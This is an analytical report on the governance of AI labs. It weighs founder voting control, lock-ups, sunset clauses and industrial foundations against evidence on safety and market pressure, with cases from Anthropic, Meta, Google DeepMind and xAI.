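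Protected managers raised white-collar wages by about 4% and production workers' wages by about 1%. They closed fewer old factories but also opened fewer new ones, so their companies stayed about the same size. Productivity fell, and the return on capital fell by nearly 1%. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers free from the threat of takeover preferred a "quiet life" to expanding their companies.

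The managers avoided difficult decisions and kept the peace with their staff, which neither theory of founder control quite predicts. They did not use their security for ambitious long-term projects, nor did they enrich themselves by making their companies larger. At an AI lab, a manager with those preferences might feel less urge to race a competitor. But halting a finished model is a difficult decision that upsets colleagues and customers, so a manager who wants peace may let the release go ahead. Founders with a strong sense of mission may also behave differently from the hired managers in this study, most of whom owned little of their companies.

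### Injuries and profit forecasts

Valuation studies leave out harm to people unless it affects the share price. Researchers have used the records US employers must keep of serious workplace injuries to test whether pressure from the stock market makes companies less safe.

Much of that pressure comes from profit forecasts. Stock analysts predict what a listed company will earn, and its shares can fall sharply if it earns even slightly less. eBay's share price dropped 22% after its profit for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent a share below the forecast. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injury rates at companies that met or just beat forecasts with rates at companies that missed or comfortably beat them. Managers who only just reach a forecast are the most likely to have strained to do so.

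About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that barely met earnings forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other companies, according to OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*. The rate was still 5% to 15% higher after the researchers allowed for other differences. Injuries rose with output per worker and with cuts to discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision. Caskey and Ozel suggest in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), a summary on CLS Blue Sky Blog, that managers overlook a small chance of injury when a deadline is close.

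A voting waiver would not remove this pressure, because shareholders without votes can still sell. Now that Anthropic has listed, analysts can publish forecasts for it too.

The link between forecasts and injuries did weaken where someone other than shareholders made injuries expensive for the company. It was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

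Market attention can also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, a study in *Management Science*, found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed, especially those with weak internal oversight. The two findings are compatible, because steady scrutiny may discourage neglect in general, while an approaching target gives managers a reason to cut corners in a particular quarter. A lab that shields itself from investors might reduce the pressure to cut corners but also lose some of the protection that scrutiny provides.

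### What happens when a company leaves the stock market

In a private equity buyout, an investment firm buys a whole company and takes it off the stock market, away from quarterly forecasts. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) compared workplaces at 244 listed US companies bought this way between 1997 and 2007 with workplaces of similar size in the same industry. From the four years before a buyout to the four years after, yearly injuries per 100 employees fell by 0.74 to 1.00 more than at the comparison workplaces, a drop of 11% to 15%. Government inspectors who arrived without warning also found fewer violations, so the companies were probably not just hiding injuries.

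Injuries fell most at companies that many analysts had followed and whose big investors had traded frequently, which suggests that relief from short-term pressure helped. In their 2018 draft, Cohn and colleagues stated this conclusion firmly and reported no similar decline at companies that had already been private. In the final version, they called any conclusion about short-term thinking speculative, because analyst coverage and investor trading could reflect other differences between companies.

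The most important difference between a buyout and a voting waiver is that a buyout replaces thousands of scattered shareholders with one owner that has full control and a large financial stake. Executives told the researchers that their new owners collected more information and monitored the business more closely, including its safety in some cases. The study therefore supports having an attentive owner with a longer horizon, but it is poor evidence for freeing managers from oversight. Anthropic's Trust does not have this kind of monitoring role in daily operations.

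Injuries fell less after buyouts that used more borrowed money, although the researchers had debt figures for only some companies. Anthropic's fixed payments to its cloud suppliers could create the same kind of pressure as debt.

### Coal mines and rare accidents

Most workplace injuries are sprains, bruises and cuts, whereas AI labs worry most about rare, severe harms. Coal mining offers a closer comparison. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) studied 4,257 US coal mines, some of which moved between private and listed owners. It compared the same mine under different owners, so the type of coal and the natural hazards stayed largely the same.

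Gilje and Wittry found that when a mine came under a listed company's ownership, violations that inspectors linked to unlikely accidents rose by nearly 57%. They found no sign that listed companies took the most obvious risks. Deaths rose about fourfold relative to the sample's average. Coal output per hour of mining rose by 13.2%, which would add nearly $3.2 million a year to the average mine's profit if wages stayed the same.

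The whole effect occurred in years when coal prices were falling. Distant shareholders cannot easily tell whether low profits come from bad luck or bad management, so managers who fear the blame have a reason to push production. This study supports voting waivers more than any other research on safety, because a founder whom shareholders cannot dismiss should have less to fear. But it compares listed owners with private ones, not founder-controlled listed companies with other listed companies, so it cannot show that a waiver alone would have saved lives.

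Outside scrutiny also affected safety. When the federal mine regulator closed or moved inspection offices and inspectors had farther to travel, violations and output rose at listed companies' mines but not at private ones. A study by Christensen and colleagues (2017), which Gilje and Wittry discuss, found that safety improved and productivity fell after a new law made listed mine owners include safety records in their financial reports. These companies became safer without a change in who held the votes.

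### Why injuries are an imperfect guide to AI accidents

Companies get frequent feedback on ordinary injuries. If a factory cuts its training budget, managers will probably see the effect in the accident log within a year or two and can reverse the decision. An AI lab that shortens its safety tests may see no harm from ten releases and still learn little about the risk of the eleventh. The mining study partly avoids this problem because it counts violations as well as deaths, but it still needed decades of records from thousands of mines.

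The people at risk are also different. Workers can report hazards, join a union, claim compensation or quit, and their injuries cost the employer money. Cohn and colleagues found that private equity firms were more likely to take a company public again, usually the most profitable way to sell it, when its injury rate had fallen further. Owners may have made workplaces safer partly because it was profitable. People harmed by a misused AI model may have no connection to the lab, and their losses may not appear in its accounts.

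Even private mine owners seem to have cared mostly about people near them. In Gilje and Wittry's data, private mines were safer than listed ones only when they were near the company's headquarters, where owners and managers were likely to live among the miners. An AI lab's products reach people all over the world, so this kind of local loyalty would protect few of those at risk.

The largest accidents would also cost the public more than a company's owners could lose. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage. Its shareholders could lose their entire investment and bear only a tenth of the cost. A founder with 12% of the stock would bear about 1.2%, and one who had given away four fifths of that stake would bear about 0.24%. The owners would therefore have a financial reason to accept more risk than the public would want, no matter how the company divided its votes.

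## Do lock-ups and time limits on voting power change investors' behaviour?

Some companies try to make shareholders more patient instead of taking away their votes. Lock-ups delay share sales after a listing, and loyalty shares give extra votes to people who keep their stock for years. Sunset clauses limit how long founders keep their special votes.

### What a lock-up is for

Insiders sign lock-ups with the banks that manage a listing. These usually last 180 days, though the banks can normally release insiders early. Insiders know more about the company than new buyers do and often own far more stock. If they could all sell on the first day, buyers would worry about what the sellers knew, and the price might collapse.

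*The Role of Lockups in Initial Public Offerings* (Brav and Gompers, 2003) compared several explanations for lock-ups using 2,794 listings. Insiders accepted longer lock-ups at companies where new shareholders had more reason to fear mistreatment. This suggests that a lock-up works as a commitment to the people buying the stock, but it includes no commitment to anyone else.

### What happens when lock-ups end

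Field and Hanka (2001), in *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups*, studied 1,948 lock-ups at companies that listed in the United States between 1988 and 1997. Insiders sold little while the lock-ups lasted. When they ended, average trading volume rose permanently by about 40%, and share prices over three days were about 1.5% lower than the market's movements would predict. Venture capital funds sold more aggressively than executives did.

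The fall is odd because investors know the date in advance, so the price should already reflect it. Insiders may sell more than other investors expect, or those investors may buy so much extra stock only at a lower price. Bradley and colleagues (2001) examined 2,529 companies from the same decade and found that the losses were concentrated in those backed by venture capital.

These studies suggest that a lock-up changes when investors sell but does little to make them want to keep their shares. The price effect is also modest. At Anthropic's offer price, a 1.5% fall would reduce the company's value by about $17 billion, or $1.25 a share. But the estimates may not apply to the largest recent listings, because those companies released insiders' shares in many stages.

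### Anthropic's terms compared with SpaceX's

Anthropic's lock-ups cover about 15.5 billion shares, including stock it has promised but not yet issued, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). On opening day, insiders other than the founders could sell 10% of their locked-up stock, and four more releases follow between December 15, 2026 and February 2, 2027. These are the earliest possible dates, and caps and other conditions apply, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026).

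Together, the first five releases unlock up to 1.6 billion shares, more than the company and its founders sold in the offering. Another 1.7 billion unlock after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. By then, holders could have sold about a fifth of the locked-up shares, and further releases follow later results.

The founders wait longer and can sell 29% of their shares about 180 days after the listing, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Those shares number about 480 million and are worth about $40 billion at the offer price. The founders had already sold about 1.4% of their stock in the offering. By contrast, no existing shareholders sold in SpaceX's offering, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.

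SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, listed in June 2026 with a different lock-up schedule. Quartz (2026) and Morningstar describe its stages for most insiders, and Webull gives the dates from the final prospectus.

| | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| First release | Opening day: 10% of non-founder insiders' locked-up shares | Day 55, after the first earnings report: 20%, or 30% if the share price was high enough |
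| Releases on fixed dates | Days 27, 48, 62 and 76: about 1.3 billion shares in all | Days 70, 90, 105, 120 and 135: 7% each |
| Next release tied to results | About 1.7 billion shares after the 2026 results | 28% after third-quarter results |
| Founders | 29% after about 180 days, the rest within 365 | Musk: nothing for 366 days, then everything |
| Certain large investors | In stages, up to 365 days | Between 240 and 420 days |

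Companies stagger lock-up releases to steady the share price and to treat groups of holders differently, for example by restricting top executives for longer, as BNN Bloomberg (2026) explained. A staged release also lets employees sell some stock before a long fall in the price. Shares in the AI chipmaker Cerebras dropped sharply in the six months after its listing, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

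Releasing locked-up shares in stages has a drawback if a payout depends on good news. SpaceX's insiders could sell the extra 10% only if the stock traded at $175.50 or more, at least 30% above its $135 offer price, on five of the ten trading days before the earnings report. Anthropic's employees can sell another 35% of their locked-up shares after the 2026 results. Neither company's terms reward anyone for ignoring safety, but a model delay announced just before such a date could cost staff a lot of money. Employees who opposed the delay would then have a personal reason to argue for waiting until the date had passed.

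Early trading in Anthropic's stock provides little evidence so far about the effect of lock-ups. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $81.91 on November 24, three weeks before the December release. Insiders may have sold up to 315 million shares on the first day, when investors traded 857 million. Novaknown found no market sales reported by directors or officers up to November 26, but other employees do not have to report theirs.

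### Why a lock-up cannot replace a voting waiver

Lock-ups have little effect on control. Musk, for example, could not sell any SpaceX shares for a year but still had about 82% of the votes, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic's founders would keep control even if they sold all the stock their first lock-up release allows. The final prospectus lists 7.73 billion Class A shares, of which the founders own about 21%. Together with Class F, this gives them about 61% of general votes, which would fall to about 58% if they sold the 29% of their stock allowed in the first release. The starting figure would be 59% if only Amazon, Google and the private-sale buyers were counted as holders of Class N.

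When a lock-up ends, Amazon and Google can sell their Class N shares, which generally gain votes when outsiders buy them, so the total number of votes can increase. The lock-up delays these sales but does not bind the buyers, who can resell the shares immediately.

A lock-up also ends long before a safety commitment would. A promise to test models before release has to hold for as long as the lab keeps building more capable ones. If that is ten years, a 180-day lock-up covers about 5% of it and a one-year lock-up covers 10%. OpenAI's investors accepted the nonprofit's control in 2019. A one-year ban on selling signed then would have expired in 2020, but the board dismissed Sam Altman more than four years after investors accepted its control.

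### Extra votes for patient shareholders

Under tenure voting, also called loyalty shares, every share starts with the same number of votes and gains more if its owner keeps it for a set time. Aflac, an American insurer, gives each share one vote at first and ten once the same owner has held it for four years.

In the 100-share company, where the founders own 10 shares, the founders gain control only if their investors keep selling. If only the founders hold their shares for four years, they have 100 of 190 votes, or 53%, the same as with ten-vote founder shares. If every other shareholder also holds for four years, all the shares have ten votes and the founders are back to 10%.

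France's Florange law of 2014 made a version of this the default. Registered shares in listed companies get double votes after two years with the same owner. A company can keep one vote per share if shareholders approve it with two thirds of the votes cast at a meeting.

Becht, Kamisarenka and Pajuste (2020) studied France's switch to double votes by default in *Loyalty Shares with Tenure Voting*. Many French companies already had double votes, and most of those with one vote per share opted out, so the new default changed few companies' voting rules. Because companies could easily opt out, the law is a poor test of how loyalty shares affect investors, but it does show that shareholders usually chose equal votes when they could.

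Renault was an exception, because the French state wanted the double votes. The law was meant to reward long-term shareholding, but it gave the state a reason to buy shares for a single shareholder vote. In April 2015, weeks before Renault's shareholders were due to vote on opting out, the state raised its stake from about 15% to nearly 20%. About 60% of the votes favored opting out, short of the required two thirds, so the double votes stayed. The state sold the additional shares in 2017.

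Early plans for the Long-Term Stock Exchange, which the entrepreneur Eric Ries founded in the United States, included tenure voting, but the rules that the SEC approved in 2019 do not require it. Listed companies must instead publish policies on matters such as long-term strategy, executive pay and their treatment of people affected by the business. The first two companies to list, in 2021, were the software companies Asana and Twilio, both already on the New York Stock Exchange. Because so few companies have joined, and those that did chose to, the exchange offers almost no evidence about investors' behaviour.

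Even if loyalty shares attracted patient investors, those investors might not favor caution. Amazon has held its stake in Anthropic for years and would qualify for extra votes, but it earns more when Anthropic uses more computing power. An AI lab that adopted loyalty voting for all its shares could give more voting power to investors that are also its suppliers.

### How sunset clauses work

A sunset clause usually turns high-vote shares into ordinary ones. Companies use three main triggers, sometimes in combination:

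- A date. Groupon, the discount-voucher company, listed in 2011 with a five-year limit, and its two main classes became one in October 2016.
- The founder's departure or death. At Snap, a founder's ten-vote shares convert to one-vote shares nine months after the founder dies, but leaving the company does not trigger conversion.
- A minimum stake. Snap's ten-vote shares also convert if a founder keeps less than 30% of the number held at listing.

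Large investors have mostly campaigned for fixed expiry dates on dual-class share structures. In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other big shareholders, asked the main US exchanges to require new dual-class companies to set their unequal voting rights to expire within seven years. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, proposed letting shareholders unconnected to the founder vote on whether to extend the structure when it expires.

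Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, presented the most direct evidence in a 2018 speech, *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*. His office compared companies that had listed with dual-class shares during a period of about 15 years. Seven or more years after listing, companies whose founders could keep control forever traded at a significant discount to those with sunset clauses. This fits the finding that the early premium on dual-class companies fades after about six years.

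The comparison doesn't prove that sunsets caused the difference, because founders who expect to run their companies well may be more willing to accept a time limit. As in other valuation studies, a discount could also partly reflect spending that protected the public.

Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2019) argue in *The Problem of Sunsets* that no single time limit suits every company. A date set at listing may arrive while the founder is still doing well, or long after the founder has begun to do harm. They prefer limits triggered by events, such as the founder leaving.

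Founders can sometimes postpone the end of their extra voting power. The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, had a rule that would end its dual-class shares once the high-vote class fell below 10% of all stock. In 2020, as that point approached, the board proposed delaying the change for up to five years. Other investors approved the proposal by a majority of their shares, and a Delaware court dismissed a challenge in 2022. Investors were evidently willing to renew a founder's control at a company that was doing well for them. They might be less willing at a lab that had just given up a year's growth for safety.

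### The dilemma for a safety commitment

If Anthropic had adopted a seven-year sunset at its listing, Class F would end in November 2033, and any investor who wanted faster releases would know how long to wait. The protection would also weaken before it expired, because founders considering a costly delay in 2032 would know that Class A holders might replace them a year later.

Without a fixed end date, the founders have no such deadline, but shareholders cannot remove founders who become careless. Anthropic has chosen this risk, since Class F has no end date.

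A minimum-stake rule would penalize the donations that Anthropic's founders have pledged. If Class F ended when the founders owned less than 10% of the stock, they would lose it after giving away about a fifth of their shares. Investors like such rules because they keep founders' wealth tied to the share price, but that tie is partly a drawback for a safety commitment.

Letting outside shareholders vote on an extension avoids an arbitrary end date but gives the decision to the people whose pressure the structure was meant to resist. They would have good reason to renew the protection if it had made them money, but little if it had cost them money, even if the public had benefited.

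The dilemma is less severe if the founders' votes do not all pass to investors. At Anthropic, the Trust would still choose most of the board after Class F ended, so a sunset on the founders' power would not give Class A holders control of the board. A lab could go further by transferring the founders' votes, when they expire, to a body with no financial stake. That would remove the date on which investors take over, but the lab would depend on the people who run that body and on whoever can replace them.

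## How have founder-controlled technology companies treated safety promises?

Founders whose special voting rights never expire can ignore other shareholders for as long as they like. The founders of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX have such rights, and all three companies build advanced AI models. SpaceX does so through xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, which it bought in early 2026.

| Company | Founders in control | Votes | Cash-flow rights | Wedge |
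|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.6% | 13.4% | +47 points |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | about 52% | about 11% | +41 points |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | about 82% | about 42% | +40 points |

The Meta figures come from *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). The figures for Alphabet, Google's parent company, are approximate and date from 2025.

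Before SpaceX listed in June 2026, Musk held 12.3% of its one-vote Class A shares and 93.6% of its ten-vote Class B shares, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). If both classes have the same cash-flow rights, he owned about half of the stock. An amended prospectus put his share of the votes after the offering at more than 82%, according to JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026). If that drop came entirely from additional Class A shares, his share of the stock fell to about 42%. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) had given the same figure in April.

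### Meta's shareholders and child safety

The gap between Zuckerberg's voting power and his ownership stake is about as wide as it is for Anthropic's founders, but Meta has nothing like Anthropic's Trust, so he can choose every director himself. People who buy Meta's Class A shares in effect waive their votes.

Most outside shareholder votes at Meta backed a child-safety proposal in each year from 2021 to 2024, but Zuckerberg's votes defeated all four. Outside support was 56% in 2021, 57% in 2022, 54% in 2023 and 59% in 2024, according to Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026). Proxy Impact campaigned for these proposals, but the Illinois State Treasurer's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) gives the same figure for 2024.

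A 2024 proposal for a report on misinformation from generative AI also failed. It won 16.7% of all votes, according to Open MIC's *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META*, and about 53% of outside votes by the Treasurer's estimate.

Meta publishes only combined vote totals. To estimate the outside vote, investors assume that Zuckerberg voted all his Class B shares as management recommended, and subtract those votes. In 2026, for example, a proposal to give every share one vote received 1,312.7 million votes in favor and 3,647.7 million against. The newsletter post *Meta AGM Results* attributes about 3,418.9 million of the votes against to Zuckerberg. Excluding them leaves 228.8 million votes against and raises support from 26% to 85%.

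The vote counts in this table, in millions, come from Meta's *Form 8-K* (2025) and Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026).

| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Support, all votes | Support, outside votes (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | One vote per share | 1,286.6 | 3,701.6 | 26% | 82% |
| 2025 | Report on child safety | 669.3 | 4,314.0 | 13% | 43% |
| 2026 | One vote per share | 1,312.7 | 3,647.7 | 26% | 85% |
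| 2026 | Report on tying executives' pay to child safety | 169.2 | 4,777.0 | 3% | 11% |
| 2026 | Data-protection review of AI chatbots | 327.5 | 4,629.4 | 7% | 21% |

People who design voting waivers for AI labs usually want to limit the power of impatient investors, but Meta's share structure has also let its founder outvote shareholders who asked for more safety.

Even with one vote per share, the child-safety proposals would probably have failed. Zuckerberg would still have had about 343 million votes, one for each Class B share. At 2025 turnout, a proposal he opposed would have needed about 61% of outside votes to pass, and none of the four reached that. The 2026 proposal for one vote per share would have passed with about 70%.

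The proposals also asked only for reports, and a shareholder who votes for a report on harm to children may not be willing to lose advertising revenue to reduce that harm. Support fell to 43% in 2025, and the 2026 proposal, which also involved executives' pay, won only 11%. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* describes how the number of proposals on social issues has declined across the market over several years, so investors may be losing interest in such issues more generally.

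Outside shareholders don't want Zuckerberg gone either. *Meta AGM Results* estimates that about 79% of outside votes supported his re-election to the board in 2026. The proposal for equal votes was moderate. According to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, it suggested phasing out the special shares within seven years or another period that the board could justify.

### Who made Meta change

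Proxy Impact cites two occasions when Zuckerberg allegedly overruled his staff on safety. In the first, he rejected a formal proposal to ban Instagram beauty filters, which Meta's researchers had linked to poor self-image among teenagers. The second concerned Meta's AI chatbots. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta had loosened their safeguards over employees' objections, and that the chatbots then took part in sexual role-play with users who said they were minors. Meta denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards.

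Rivals seem to have influenced the chatbot decision more than investors did. According to the Journal, Zuckerberg told staff that he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out again. Nobody could have dismissed him for moving more slowly, but he was afraid of losing users to other companies, and a voting waiver does not address that fear.

Courts and governments eventually obtained payments and product changes from Meta that shareholders had not. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about child safety. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million. Meta's shares fell 8% after the verdicts. In August the company agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and change Facebook and Instagram to settle states' claims (Deese, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*).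 Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists daily time limits that teenagers cannot turn off, nighttime blocks on the apps, and muted notifications during school hours.

These changes came five years after the first of the four shareholder majorities. A board that answered to outside investors might have acted sooner, if only to avoid the legal costs. But it might also have waited for the verdicts, because the features parents worried about were earning money until then.

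### Meta's new non-voting shares

Zuckerberg's percentage of Meta's votes has grown from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6% now. Meta bought back Class A shares with its spare cash, which reduced everyone else's votes. It has stopped because it needs the cash for AI. Its spending on data centers and equipment reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Meta issued Class A shares to raise money or pay employees, Zuckerberg's percentage would fall.

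In October 2026 Meta announced a plan to issue stock without reducing Zuckerberg's voting control. Every shareholder is to receive one non-voting Class C share for each share they own, and Meta can then use Class C shares to raise money, buy companies and pay staff. Hoffman (2026), in *Meta plans nonvoting shares, eyeing more stock sales*, presented the plan as a way to fund Meta's AI ambitions. But according to the filing that Gerut describes, Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling voting stock before Zuckerberg lost his majority, so its need for money doesn't explain the timing very well.

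Zuckerberg also had personal reasons, since he wanted to keep control while funding his philanthropy and preparing for a wealth tax that California was about to put to voters. He can sell 20% of his new shares immediately, worth about $23.8 billion, which would cut his cash-flow rights from 13.4% to about 12.1% without reducing his votes. He can sell the other 80% only if he also sells or converts an equal number of voting shares, which limits how far the gap between his voting and cash-flow rights can widen.

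A committee of three directors negotiated these terms and won some concessions from Zuckerberg, even though he could replace them at will. At one point they discussed resigning. He had first asked for 20 Class C shares for every existing share, plus a pay package, which the committee called "excessive", according to *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026).

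The shareholders who sued on October 27 think they won too little. They allege that Zuckerberg "bullied" the committee by threatening to leave California and block any issue of new voting shares, and that its members were not independent of him. They want the Delaware Court of Chancery to stop the plan before it takes effect on January 19, 2027.

At Facebook, as at OpenAI, people who could not win a vote found more leverage in the law. *Facebook Investors Approve Mark Zuckerberg's Three-Class Share Structure* (Griffith, 2016) reported that shareholders had approved a similar class of stock, which would have let Zuckerberg give away most of his shares and keep control. His own votes counted toward that approval. Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, days before a lawsuit over it was due to go to trial.

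### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google created non-voting Class C shares in 2014, for much the same reason as Meta. It had been using voting stock to pay staff and buy companies, which diluted its founders' control. After shareholders sued, Google agreed to compensate Class C holders if their shares traded well below the voting shares, and in 2015 it paid them about $522 million. Investors evidently put some value on a vote, even though the founders could always outvote them.

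In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab led by Demis Hassabis. DeepMind's founders reportedly agreed to sell only if Google promised not to use their technology for military purposes and to set up an ethics board. Google never publicly named the board's members.

DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021. They wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's because they believed no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google refused, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff in April 2021 that the talks were over.

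DeepMind had little leverage over Google, which owned all its shares and paid for its research and computers. In 2019 DeepMind lost about £477 million, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed it. The researchers could have threatened to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but they had no offer like Microsoft's to hire the whole lab.

No outside investor is known to have opposed DeepMind's plan, and none had the votes to stop it. Alphabet's managers decided to keep control of a subsidiary they expected to be valuable. Insulating a parent company from its shareholders does not make a lab inside it more independent, and may make the lab less so, because the lab cannot appeal to anyone above the founders.

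Competition then tied DeepMind more closely to Google's products. In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab.

### Google's pledge on weapons

Google made its best-known safety promise under pressure from its employees. In 2018 thousands of them protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms.

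On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list. In a post about the new principles, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. They said companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but does not rule out weapons.

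The stated reason was rivalry between countries, and commercial rivals had already moved in the same direction. In late 2024, Meta opened its models to US defense agencies, Anthropic agreed to supply its models to them through the software company Palantir, and OpenAI announced a partnership with the defense company Anduril. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is a tiny amount for Alphabet, so this contract alone can hardly explain the change, though Google may have expected much larger ones to follow.

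Shareholders had no say in making the pledge or in dropping it. Page and Brin could have made it very hard to break by writing the ban on weapons into Alphabet's charter. The board would then have needed a shareholder vote to remove it, and the two founders control that vote. Instead, they left the ban as a company policy that executives could change with a blog post.

Employees had less influence the second time. About 200 DeepMind staff had signed a letter in May 2024 urging Google to end its military contracts, compared with the thousands who protested in 2018. Large tech companies had laid off tens of thousands of people since 2018, so staff may have been less confident of finding other jobs.

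### xAI loses its public purpose

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation. By May 2024, a few months after Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission, xAI had given up that status. CNBC found the change in state records more than a year later. xAI gave no public reason. It was raising $6 billion at the time, so investors may have preferred an ordinary corporation, but no evidence has emerged that they asked for one.

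Losing its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) made little practical difference to xAI, because that status places so few limits on directors. But xAI also had no trust or foundation, so its public purpose then depended entirely on Musk.

xAI merged with X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in early 2026, as Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) recounts. The lab is now one part of a rocket and satellite company. SpaceX's public shareholders cannot vote on xAI separately, and with about 18% of the votes between them, Musk's fellow shareholders could not win if they did. Like Anthropic, SpaceX also counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules.

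Users of X discovered that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in underwear or bikinis. xAI first limited the feature on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. On January 14, 2026, X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people in this way for anyone.

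CNN reported that Musk had complained inside xAI about restrictions on its image generator before the scandal. If so, the founder drove the permissive policy, and governments forced its reversal within about two weeks. On January 6, while the images were still spreading, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. The investors could have made new safeguards a condition of their funding, but nobody has said that any of them did.

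Two younger labs have reportedly also left control with their founders and created no outside body to oversee them. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines, where her board vote reportedly outweighs all the other directors' votes combined. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, says its business model keeps safety "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Sutskever reportedly turned down Meta's offer to buy the lab in 2025, which is some evidence that he meant it. Neither lab has a long enough public record to judge.

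### Investments that shareholders might have stopped

Supporters of founder control argue that it protects long-term projects. Fortune (2016) described Facebook's proposal for its first non-voting class of stock as a defense against activist investors, who buy enough shares to influence the board and then press for quick returns.

Meta's virtual-reality division is the clearest example of a founder resisting investor pressure. In October 2022 Brad Gerstner, whose investment firm Altimeter owned Meta stock, published a letter asking Mark Zuckerberg to cut the workforce by at least 20% and to spend no more than $5 billion a year on the "metaverse", Meta's plan for shared virtual worlds. The shares fell by about a quarter on one day that week. At most companies, the chief executive would then have had to shrink the project or fight to keep the job. Zuckerberg kept spending, and the division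 lost more than $70 billion between 2021 and 2025.

DeepMind is a more successful case. Its AlphaFold system predicted protein structures and earned Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But DeepMind's 2019 loss was only about 2% of Alphabet's profit that year, so ordinary shareholders would probably have tolerated it. xAI costs its owner far more. SpaceX, including xAI, lost $4.27 billion on revenue of $4.69 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Musk can sustain losses at that rate as long as the company can fund them.

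A founder could protect expensive safety work in the same way. Zuckerberg could have spent $7 billion, a tenth of the metaverse losses, on protecting children, and no shareholder could have stopped him. Most outside shareholders who voted between 2021 and 2024 were asking him to pay more attention to the problem, so the main obstacle was his own priorities.

Zuckerberg did give way to investors on staffing. Two weeks after Gerstner's letter, Meta announced 11,000 layoffs, and another 10,000 followed in 2023. The falling share price had made it harder to pay and keep staff with stock, and had shrunk Zuckerberg's own fortune. CNBC reported in 2023 that the cuts removed more than 100 jobs related to trust, integrity and responsibility. Meanwhile, spending on virtual reality continued to rise.

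## Do trusts and foundations that hold the votes keep to their purpose?

The founders of Meta and SpaceX have kept their votes. Other founders have given theirs to a trust or foundation with a written purpose, hoping it will follow that purpose after they die. Founders in northern Europe have done this for more than a century, so the arrangement has a much longer record than any AI lab.

### Who runs an industrial foundation?

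A company's founder irrevocably gives the controlling shares to an industrial foundation. Nobody owns the foundation, so nobody can demand its profits or vote out its board. The board often chooses its own successors, although some charters reserve seats for employees or let an outside body appoint members. Founding families remain active on many of these boards.

An industrial foundation's charter typically makes owning the company the foundation's most important objective, according to *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018). Grants to science or charity often come second. The foundation must also preserve its capital, and as long as its purpose remains valid, only bankruptcy can dissolve it.

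Denmark has more of these foundations than most countries, and the Danish Business Authority supervises them. It checks that boards follow the charter and the law, but does not run the companies. It must approve charter changes and can remove board members who seriously neglect their duties. In the United States, heavy fines on foundations that control 20% or more of a business have kept the arrangement rare.

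The split between votes and money varies widely:

| Company | Who holds the votes | Votes | Cash-flow rights | Wedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | Novo Nordisk Foundation | 77% | 28% | +49 points |
| Bosch | Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand | 93% | almost none | +93 points |
| Patagonia | Patagonia Purpose Trust | 100% | 2% | +98 points |
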